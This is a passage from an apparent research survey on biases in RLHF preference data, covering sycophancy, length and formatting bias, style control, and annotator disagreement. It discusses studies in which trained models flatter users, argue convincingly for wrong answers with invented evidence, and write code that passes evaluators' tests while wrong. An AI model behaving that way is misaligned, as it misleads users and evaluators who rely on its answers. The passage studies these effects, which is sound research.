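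Part of the conflict comes from what the two studies counted. Hou and colleagues measured the spread of sources by their entropy:

$$C_D = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

$n$ is the number of different sources and $p_i$ is the share of all citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites four papers once each has an entropy of 2, and so does an answer that cites the same four papers three times each, for a total of 12 citations. The negative effect of citation count therefore reflects a dislike of extra citations that add no variety. Miroyan and colleagues did not separate variety from quantity, so some of the advantage they found for heavily cited answers could come from a preference for more different sources.

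The annotators also differed. Those on SciArena were researchers with access to the cited papers, and they may have found repeated citations tiresome. ResearchQA, a much smaller dataset, shows a similar pattern. In 169 comparisons by annotators who had or were studying for PhDs, each standard deviation increase in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points. The chance fell 6.5 points for the same increase in citations and 10.1 points for the same increase in mismatches, such as a "[7]" in the text with no seventh entry in the reference list.

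That last result shows that experts notice careless referencing, but an annotator can spot a missing entry without opening any papers. Neither dataset was analysed for whether the cited papers support the claims, so we cannot tell from these results whether researchers would be better than the volunteers at rejecting irrelevant citations.

### Agreeing with the user

A response can also get a better label by agreeing with whoever asked the question, even when the facts don't justify it, which is usually called sycophancy. Annotators who asked the question themselves may like hearing that they are right. Those judging responses to someone else's question don't have that motive, but a well-argued case for the asker's mistake can still persuade them.

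Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether crowdworkers preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs, using HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworker labels produced for the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated beliefs, and used these features to predict which response the crowdworkers preferred. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter preference model (also called a reward model) trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also increased that chance.

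"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether crowdworkers prefer a correction when a user is plainly wrong. For each of 266 misconceptions, five crowdworkers without internet access compared a reply that explained the mistake with one that agreed with it convincingly. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. These crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their choices. When they chose the wrong reply, they seem to have been unable to tell which was right. The test was also hard, because the sycophantic reply was the one a preference model rated highest out of 4,096.

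The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had similar weaknesses. It scored the convincing sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Anthropic had trained the model on both human and AI labels, though the labels for helpfulness came from people.

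More recent work suggests that annotators' preference for agreement is weaker and less consistent than this might imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They used a language model to judge both how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset whose annotators were recruited in five countries to study differences in values.

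In the first two datasets, the gap was about 14 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, so the agreeable response was also the accurate one. When the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. One plausible reason for the difference is that Arena voters were judging replies to their own messages, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were only imagining themselves as the user. These figures may be imprecise, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with only about 100, the standard error on the 23.4 would be around 8 points.

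Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery and models learn to flatter from them. The results don't rule out a subtler problem, in which a reward model learns that agreement is good, but not when it is good, because most users in the dataset are right.

Experiments with people discussing their own opinions and problems give stronger grounds for concern, though they collected ratings rather than preference labels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 398 people each used one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy or improve an email. The version instructed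 to put accuracy first kept to the truth under pressure in 81.9% of benchmark tests, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Yet participants found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

The most sycophantic version did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. People may dislike contradiction more than they enjoy extra praise, or the study, with about 50 people per version in each task, may have been too small to show a difference. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody directly compared an accurate answer with a flattering one.

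Training can amplify a preference for agreement even when corrections score better on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic responses are over-represented among the responses with the highest rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. Every correction scores 1. Half of the agreeing responses are persuasive and score 2, and the other half are clumsy and score −1, for an average of 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/0.5}$. The factor averages 27.4 for agreeing responses and is 7.4 for corrections, so the share that agree becomes

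$$\frac{0.2 \times 27.4}{0.2 \times 27.4 + 0.8 \times 7.4} \approx 48\%$$

Almost all of that 48% consists of the persuasive responses, which are the ones annotators are least likely to catch.

In practice, training on preference labels has had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that during this training, Anthropic's Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to what the user liked and to repeat a user's mistakes. But it was already sycophantic before this training began, so preference labels can't be the only cause. When the researchers instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell.

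### Whether training teaches models to mislead

If annotators approve wrong answers that sound right, a model could learn to produce them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this happens under ordinary training. The result has been widely cited, but other researchers have since found serious faults in the experiment.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, a model wrote a program. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model for each task and had people judge its output from before and after RLHF. For QuALITY they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and one on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For APPS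 there weren't enough human judgments, so they rewarded programs for passing each problem's two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who tended to write a few simple tests of their own.

The 35 evaluators for QuALITY were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They judged each output as correct or incorrect instead of giving preference labels, so their mistakes could be counted exactly. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

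| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. False positives rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY, with the task-specific reward, and by 18.3 on APPS. The increases weren't due to less effort by the evaluators, who used their full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after the model was trained and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. According to their comments, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every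 test the evaluators wrote.

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who originally wanted to build on this work, describe two problems they found in the QuALITY code. It cut the stories so short that, for 86–88% of the questions, the model being trained could not have worked out the answer. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. The model therefore couldn't learn to be right in most cases, and its reward barely depended on whether it was right, so it could learn almost nothing except how to sound persuasive.

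A rerun of the training used a newer model that could process a whole story, along with the Chatbot Arena reward. Both the policy and the reward model received full stories, and the setup included instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%, the level expected from guessing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then kept the new model and instructions but withheld the missing text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that the text matters a great deal for learning the right answers. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This suggests that the older model or its instructions also contributed to that pattern, although their summary attributes it entirely to the missing text.

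Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators with little time can't check a long source either. This is true of many annotators. A QuALITY passage averages about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,750 words, so an annotator would have to read 1,250 words a minute to finish it in three minutes. A reward model that can't see the story may be a reasonable stand-in for such an annotator. But this doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer, since a chatbot can still read its own prompt when the annotator is hurried. Wen's team also didn't mention either restriction in the original paper, and presented the training as standard practice.

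The human measurements are still useful evidence. People who were paid to be right and had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers after the model's RLHF training, so optimising a model against a judge who can't check facts can make its false answers more convincing. Even before RLHF, the evaluators accepted over 40% of wrong answers on QuALITY, and the faults in the RLHF code don't affect that figure. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that an ordinary, well-built training run would have the same effect, or one of the same size.

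The programming result is more reliable, but it also has problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not rerun that experiment or the QuALITY experiment with the task-specific reward. They also did not repeat the human part of the study, so it is unknown whether people would find the corrected model's wrong answers, still 28% of the total, easier to catch. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

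## Length, formatting and what training makes of them

Length bias is a preference for longer responses beyond what their content justifies. It is hard to measure because longer responses often contain more information, so how often annotators choose them reflects both the bias and a reasonable preference for detail.

Singhal and colleagues calculated how often always picking the longer response would match the labels in three datasets. The rate was 55.7% in WebGPT, the only one of the three labeled by annotators, who compared answers to open-ended questions. It was 59.6% in Stack, where upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange decide the winner, and 63.1% in RLCD, where a language model wrote one response to be good and the other to be bad.

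The preference for length has limits. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, found that people chose the longer answer more often as the gap in length grew, but less often once the gap passed 100 words, possibly because the longest answers contained gibberish. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length only until responses became repetitive. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest link between length and preference, and neither length nor any other single feature could reliably separate preferred responses from rejected ones.

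*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites two widely quoted figures, 57.1% for Chatbot Arena and 57.7% for PRISM, a dataset of conversations on controversial topics, as evidence that preference data favours long responses. The figures come from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, in which Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4o-mini pick the response in each pair that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", and counted how often its pick matched the human label. They therefore measure how often people preferred the response the model judged too long, which isn't quite the same as how often they preferred the longer one. On a third dataset, AlpacaEval, the match was 52.2% over about 520 pairs, too close to 50% to distinguish from chance.

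### Style control

Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes, so a developer could climb the ranking by making a model wordier. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, a correction for length and for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. The correction changed the order of the models.

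Style control adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(m_A - m_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s\Big)$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the strengths of the two models that wrote the responses. Each $z_s$ is the difference between the responses in one style feature, such as length, usually divided by the standard deviation of that difference so features are comparable. The coefficient $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly votes are associated with the feature. The fit estimates strengths and coefficients together, and it can separate them because the same models are compared many times and each sometimes writes the longer answer.

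Suppose model X beats model Y 60% of the time, and X's answers are usually one standard deviation longer. That is a gap of 0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the length coefficient is 0.25, length accounts for 0.25 of the 0.41, and X would win about 54% of votes if the answers were equally long. On Arena's rating scale, 0.25 equals about 43 points, while only 18 points separated the first and twelfth models in the September 2026 ranking.

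*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the length coefficients from four voting sites. The last column converts each coefficient into the win rate of a response one standard deviation longer than its rival, assuming the two models are equally strong.

| Site | What the chatbots answer | Length coefficient | Win rate of longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | General questions | 0.25 | 56% |
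| Vision Arena | Questions about images | 0.27 | 57% |
| Search Arena | Questions that need a web search | 0.33 | 58% |
| SciArena | Questions about scientific literature | 0.14 | 54% |

Zhao and colleagues take SciArena's low figure as a sign that its votes have less length bias. They may be right, since the voters are researchers. But SciArena also gives both models the same papers to work from and converts their answers to plain text, which could make the answers more similar in length. One standard deviation may then be fewer words than on the other sites, so the coefficient could be smaller even if voters care just as much about each extra word.

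None of these coefficients shows that people vote for a response because it is longer. If a model writes more when it has more substance to include, the length coefficient partly reflects that substance, and style control then overcorrects. Arena acknowledges the same problem with its later control for sentiment, because a cheerful response may also be a better one.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added controls for the number of emojis and the emotional tone of a response. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for how long a response took to load. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies the same idea to AI judges. It estimates which response a judge would prefer if both had the same length, and this raised the correlation between its ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjustment is incomplete,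 though. In an experiment cited by Lamparth and colleagues, one model's adjusted win rate still varied between 23% and 29% when it was asked for longer or shorter answers.

### Headings, lists and bold text

In Arena's analysis, length had by far the largest effect of any style feature, and headings, lists and bold text were "second order". Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Feedback Forensics*. They took 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, had a language model mark which response in each pair had more of a given trait, and measured how closely the marks matched people's votes. Each trait's score is Cohen's kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which the responses differ on that trait. Structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confidence 0.10. If the responses in every pair differed in verbosity, a score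 of 0.16 would mean that the wordier one won 58% of the time.

The two analyses are compatible. Arena estimated the effect of formatting between responses of the same length, whereas *Feedback Forensics* did not hold length fixed, and responses with headings and lists are usually longer. Much of the apparent preference for formatting may therefore be a preference for length, or the reverse. We can't separate the two preferences using votes alone when formatting and greater length nearly always occur together.

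Experts share these preferences, but more weakly. In MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts labeled the same 10,000 pairs, verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert labels, 0.37 in both samples of non-expert labels, and 0.38 in GPT-4-Turbo's labels. Experts and non-experts hardly differed on bold and italic text, though.

Annotators may even penalize brevity more than factual errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a significant formatting bias.

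### How training enlarges a small preference

Training enlarges a preference for length in the same way as the preference for answer A in the moon example. Suppose 57% of labels favour the longer of two otherwise equal answers. The reward model then learns to score the longer one higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.57}{0.43} \approx 0.28$$

With an illustrative KL weight $\beta$ of 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the original model's odds of writing the longer answer by $e^{0.28/0.1}$, or about 17. If the original model wrote the two answers equally often, the ideal policy writes the longer one 94% of the time.

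The table repeats this for other label shares and KL weights, again starting from an even split.

| Labels favouring the longer answer | Longer answers written, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 53% | 56% | 77% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | 94% |
| 65% | 65% | 78% | 99.8% |

The policy reproduces the annotators' split only when $\beta$ is 1. Any smaller value exaggerates the split, because training optimizes for the highest-scoring response rather than for matching the disagreement among annotators.

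This simplified calculation assumes that the reward model learns the gap exactly, that the answers differ only in length, and that training reaches the ideal policy. Real training usually stops earlier, and the gap between a good and a bad answer is often much larger than 0.28. The calculation is most relevant to choices that affect only length, such as whether to add another paragraph to an already complete answer.

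Length varies by degree, so it is also useful to know how far the average moves. For any measurable trait $f$, such as length or agreement with the user, the ideal policy changes the average by roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(f, r)$$

where the covariance measures how far the trait and the reward rise together among the original model's responses. The approximation is good when $\beta$ is large. A trait can therefore spread without any annotator liking it, as long as it tends to accompany something that they do like. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the 2026 analysis by Shapira and colleagues, is about this kind of relationship in the case of agreement with the user. Its result about the highest-scoring responses, described earlier, covers stronger training, where the average score is a poor guide.

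The formula predicts a surprisingly large increase in length. If the reward rises in a straight line with length, the original lengths follow a bell curve, and the two responses in each pair are independent, then the formula is exact and Chatbot Arena's coefficient of 0.25 gives a covariance of about 0.18, with length measured in standard deviations. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the average response becomes 1.8 standard deviations longer, making it longer than about 96% of the original responses. The straight line is the weakest assumption, since people's preference for length levels off. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which a reward model's scores also flattened beyond about 100 tokens.

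### How much of RLHF's gain was length

Singhal and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD datasets with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF at the time. Responses got longer on all three.

To see how much of the improvement in reward came from length, they sorted responses into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared the average reward before and after training within each group:

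$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\Big(\bar{R}_b^{\text{after}} - \bar{R}_b^{\text{before}}\Big)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of responses in group $b$, $N$ is the total number, and $\bar{R}_b$ is the group's average reward. If training only made responses longer, this sum would be zero even though the overall average reward had risen.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
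| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same with a KL penalty three times as strong | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Win rate over original model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over original model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is the most quoted result but one of the least certain. Responses there more than doubled in length, so few groups contained responses from both before and after training, and the comparison rests on those few. The researchers ran the version with a stronger KL penalty for this reason. Its 15.1% is probably the better estimate, and length still explains most of the gain. Stack's original responses were already close to the maximum length, so there was less to gain from lengthening them.

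The researchers then discarded the learned reward altogether and rewarded responses only for approaching a target length $L$:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Training on this formula uses no information about which answers people prefer. On WebGPT, the resulting model still beat the original model nearly as often as the ordinary RLHF model did, and on the other two datasets it did so slightly more often. With 500 test prompts per dataset, differences of one or two points are well within the margin of error.

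The judges in this comparison were language models standing in for people, and their own length bias can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward won 56% of comparisons with responses averaging 118 tokens. The longest of eight responses from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Ordinary RLHF used 230 tokens to win 58%. The KL penalty may have mattered, because it discourages a model from reaching the target length by repeating itself. Without the penalty, the length-only model averaged 167 tokens and won 53%.

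The most direct remedy would be to remove the length imbalance from the labels. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter, and by the same amount. On WebGPT, this cut the reward model's accuracy at predicting labels from 61.5% to 52.6%, below the 55.7% achieved by always picking the longer response. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9% on Stack and from 80% to 73.1% on RLCD.

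Those drops don't necessarily mean the reward models got worse. The test labels still favoured longer responses, so a model that ignores length must lose some accuracy on them, and the balanced models also had less data to learn from. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the original model and beat the ordinary RLHF policy 57% of the time, but on RLCD it won only 44% of the time. The WebGPT result does suggest that the reward model had learned little except length from about 20,000 human comparisons.

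One reason may be that length is easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward models predicted each label during training. For most pairs, the predictions showed almost no confidence either way. Nearly all the confident mistakes came from picking the longer response when the shorter one was labelled as better.

### Newer reward models

Later reward models' scores correlate much less with response length. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between length and reward among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2026 on 64 responses per prompt from a small Llama model. For four recent reward models, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.13 on general requests and from −0.02 to 0.03 on school mathematics. An older model had correlations of 0.17 and 0.30, respectively. The two studies used different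 prompts and responses, so their results are only roughly comparable, but the drop is large.

Policies trained against recent reward models also lengthen their responses less. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against one of these models with no length penalty, and its average response grew from 192 tokens to 204. The WebGPT policy's had grown from 100 to 230. But Meta had already tuned this Llama model for chat, which may have made its responses longer. If so, the increase may have been small only because there was little left to add.

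A reward model with less length bias can still respond to superficial features. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit of the reward model from their training run, which compared its scores with a leading language model's judgments of rewritten responses of the same length. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 candidate features that the language model disfavoured, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation attributed to a named official. The audit didn't test whether a trained policy would learn to produce any of these features.

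Developers can also adjust style without changing a reward model. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while a different, experimental version was on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts. On their scale from −1 to 1, the Arena version scored 0.97 for being wordier, 0.96 for using more bold and italic text and 0.95 for being more enthusiastic, so it showed more of each trait in almost every pair of responses. People who downloaded the public model after seeing the Arena results got a noticeably different model from the one tested there.

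### Padding, vagueness and flattery

Natural responses differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell how much of a reward model's preferences comes from people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the wordy version expanded one plain sentence into a long one about "notable reductions in cortisol levels". The researchers also rewrote the original response, so that both versions would show the effects of rewriting.

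Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. The verdicts of four reward models trained on Skywork, a popular collection of preference data, differed from the majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, about 40% for flattery and about 15% for lists, where people's preference was about as strong as the reward models'.

Across the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models, so people mildly disliked the padded and exaggerated versions that the reward models scored higher. Some of the wordiness of trained models therefore comes from the reward model rather than from the annotators' tastes.

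The likely source is a small imbalance in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, the response with more jargon won 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had it, and the structured response won 65.5% of the time. Skywork includes some machine-generated data, so these results don't reflect only human choices. People may also have picked the responses with jargon because those responses were more expert in other ways. A reward model learns only that jargon and winning go together, and it applies that association even to text where the jargon is empty.

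Flattery was an exception. People chose the flattering versions about half the time, and the reward models favoured them less often than that. Three commercial language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked them 75–85% of the time.

With 100 pairs per feature, each percentage has a standard error of up to 5 points, which is too small to explain the result for jargon. All the questions were single messages in English. The test is not evidence against long answers in general, because the researchers deliberately added worthless length.

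The best-known case of a flattering model involved feedback from users rather than crowdworkers. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it praised and agreed with users excessively. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users choose whether to give these ratings, and each one is for a single response to their own message, so the episode is weak evidence about crowdworkers' labels and somewhat more relevant to Arena's votes.

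### When extra length helps

Lambert defends the role of style in *Beyond “Just Style”*, arguing that it is a large part of what RLHF contributes and can't be separated cleanly from information. Readers buy a new telling of a familiar story because the telling matters. He illustrates the argument with one model's answers to the same question before and after training on preferences. The answers contain similar information, but the first is four paragraphs of prose and the second adds numbered points and sections on applications and challenges. Many readers would find the second easier to use, though not those who only wanted a definition.

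According to Lambert, answers have grown longer because training targets the average user, who prefers a full answer to a terse one. His example is Starling Beta, a 2024 model that rose ten places on Arena after RLHF, while its answers got longer in a way that apparently helped voters. But he attributes the Llama 3 models' high Arena scores to answers that were wittier and shorter than those of their rivals.

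He also accepts that developers have overdone it. Alibaba reported that training its first Qwen models on preferences raised the models' scores with human judges but lowered their benchmark scores. Olmo 3's developers chose a version that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over versions with higher chat scores.

Search Arena offers some support for the view that people want length where it is useful. Miroyan and colleagues found a length coefficient of 0.33 overall but only 0.16 for questions that ask for a single fact. Voters who equated length with effort would presumably have rewarded it equally in both cases. But the coefficient for single-fact questions is still positive, even though one line is usually enough to answer them. Existing votes can't show how much of that remaining preference is for padding. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's voting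 site, concludes that style's influence is hard to separate from real preference when people ask whatever they like.

Controlled rewriting can separate the effect of length from that of information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits the quality of a response into information mass (how much information it contains) and desirability (qualities that don't depend on length, such as consistency). One of its tests lengthens a response by copying and pasting text, which adds words but no information. A small Llama model acting as judge chose these responses far more often than a larger one did. The same test would be cheap to run on people, but it would probably underestimate how much they favor subtler padding, because copied text is so easy to notice.

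A fuller experiment would compare a short, correct answer with two longer versions of equal length, one that adds useful facts and one that adds filler. If people preferred the filler version to the short answer, that would be length bias in the strict sense. If they preferred only the version with more facts, their taste for length would be justified, and a correction that removed it would do harm. With about 200 independent judgments, a 57% preference would be two standard errors above an even split. Bharadwaj and colleagues have already done the filler half of this experiment, and people mostly did not prefer the filler version.

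Besides asking which version readers prefer, researchers could test how useful each one is. They could give each version to different readers, ask them to answer a question or complete a task with it, and record how long they took and whether they got it right. Lamparth and colleagues cite a result suggesting that more complete responses are not always more useful. After a training run that rewarded responses for meeting a checklist, AI judges rated the new responses higher for completeness but lower for correctness, relevance, concision and overall quality. That was a single run without human readers, so it would be worth repeating with people who need to use the answers.

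## How often annotators disagree with each other and with themselves

Two people who compare the same pair of chatbot responses usually pick the same winner about 60–75% of the time. Part of that range comes from how many options the annotators had. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed on 72.6% of two-way choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers themselves picked the best of four responses and agreed about 60% of the time. *UltraFeedback* (2023) allowed ties as a third option, and its annotators also agreed about 60% of the time. The table corrects these rates for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa, assuming that annotators use every option equally often.

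| Study | Options | Agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2 | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | 4 | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| *UltraFeedback* | 3 | 60% | 33% | 0.40 |

After the correction, the three studies look much alike.

Other datasets show less agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels behind MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators chose opposite winners and at least one had a strong preference.

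Published data can hide disagreement between annotators. Nvidia left the most disputed pairs out of the HelpSteer2 release, and Zhang and colleagues had to put them back. Counts in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) imply that all three annotators chose the same side in about 95% of 2,467 pairs from HelpSteer3, the successor to HelpSteer2. Raw labels on chatbot answers are very unlikely to agree that often, so Nvidia probably filtered HelpSteer3 too.

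### The limit on reward-model accuracy

Disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can appear, because the labels that test it also come from people. Suppose a share $m$ of annotators prefer the more popular response in a pair. A model that always picks that response matches a random annotator with probability $m$, while two random annotators agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. If $a$ is the average agreement across all pairs, the best achievable accuracy must satisfy

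$$a \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If annotators agree 72.6% of the time, as Ouyang and colleagues found, the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting an annotator's choice is somewhere between 72.6% and 83.6%. It is 72.6% if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 83.6% if they split about 84 to 16 on every pair. The InstructGPT reward models' accuracy of 72.4% could therefore have been almost at the limit or about 11 points below it, and the agreement rate alone doesn't determine which.

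If each test label is the majority vote of three annotators and every pair has an 84–16 split, the limit rises to 93%. On pairs where people are evenly split, the majority vote is still equally likely to favor either response.

*DualEval* (2026) shows that some reward models fall well short of the limit. It tested two on the same 891 pairs, leaving out ties. A proprietary model predicted which answer people preferred 72–88% of the time, depending on the subject, and a public one did so 57–71% of the time. Noisy labels can't explain the public model's lower scores, since both were tested on the same labels. Both did best on mathematics, perhaps because people can more easily tell which answer is right.

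### Asking the same person twice

Annotators also contradict themselves, but researchers rarely check how often. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported test-retest consistency.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) is one of the few studies to measure how often people disagree with themselves when comparing chatbot answers. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, with one answer in each pair written with access to personal details about them and the other without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

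| First judgment | Same side chosen again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The sample is tiny. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 79%, and they aren't fully independent because the same ten people made them. The gap between strong and slight preferences is only about 1.4 standard errors. Some of the 24 mismatches may have been changes to "about the same" rather than reversals.

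Still, 68% seems low for this task, because participants were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had used a language model to select pairs that differed substantially. But how much a chatbot should bring up someone's personal life is a matter of taste, and people may feel differently about it three days later.

The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, and it predicted 72.8% of them. People repeated their own strong preferences 73.9% of the time. By the formula above, that consistency would allow an accuracy of anywhere from 74% to 85%, so the model had not necessarily reached its limit.

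If each answer is an independent draw, annotators can't on average agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves on the same pairs. Some apparent differences between people may therefore come from each person's own inconsistency.

### Labels that may record no preference

Someone whose choice changes within days may have had no preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some RLHF data comes from choices like this. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People often answer without having an opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

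Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four categories, each with its own test and remedy.

| Category | What the label records | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only an answer because the task required one | Repeat the item later and look for large changes on content that gives no reason for a preference | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stood out | Change the wording but not the meaning, and see whether the answer changes | Ask the question in a better way |
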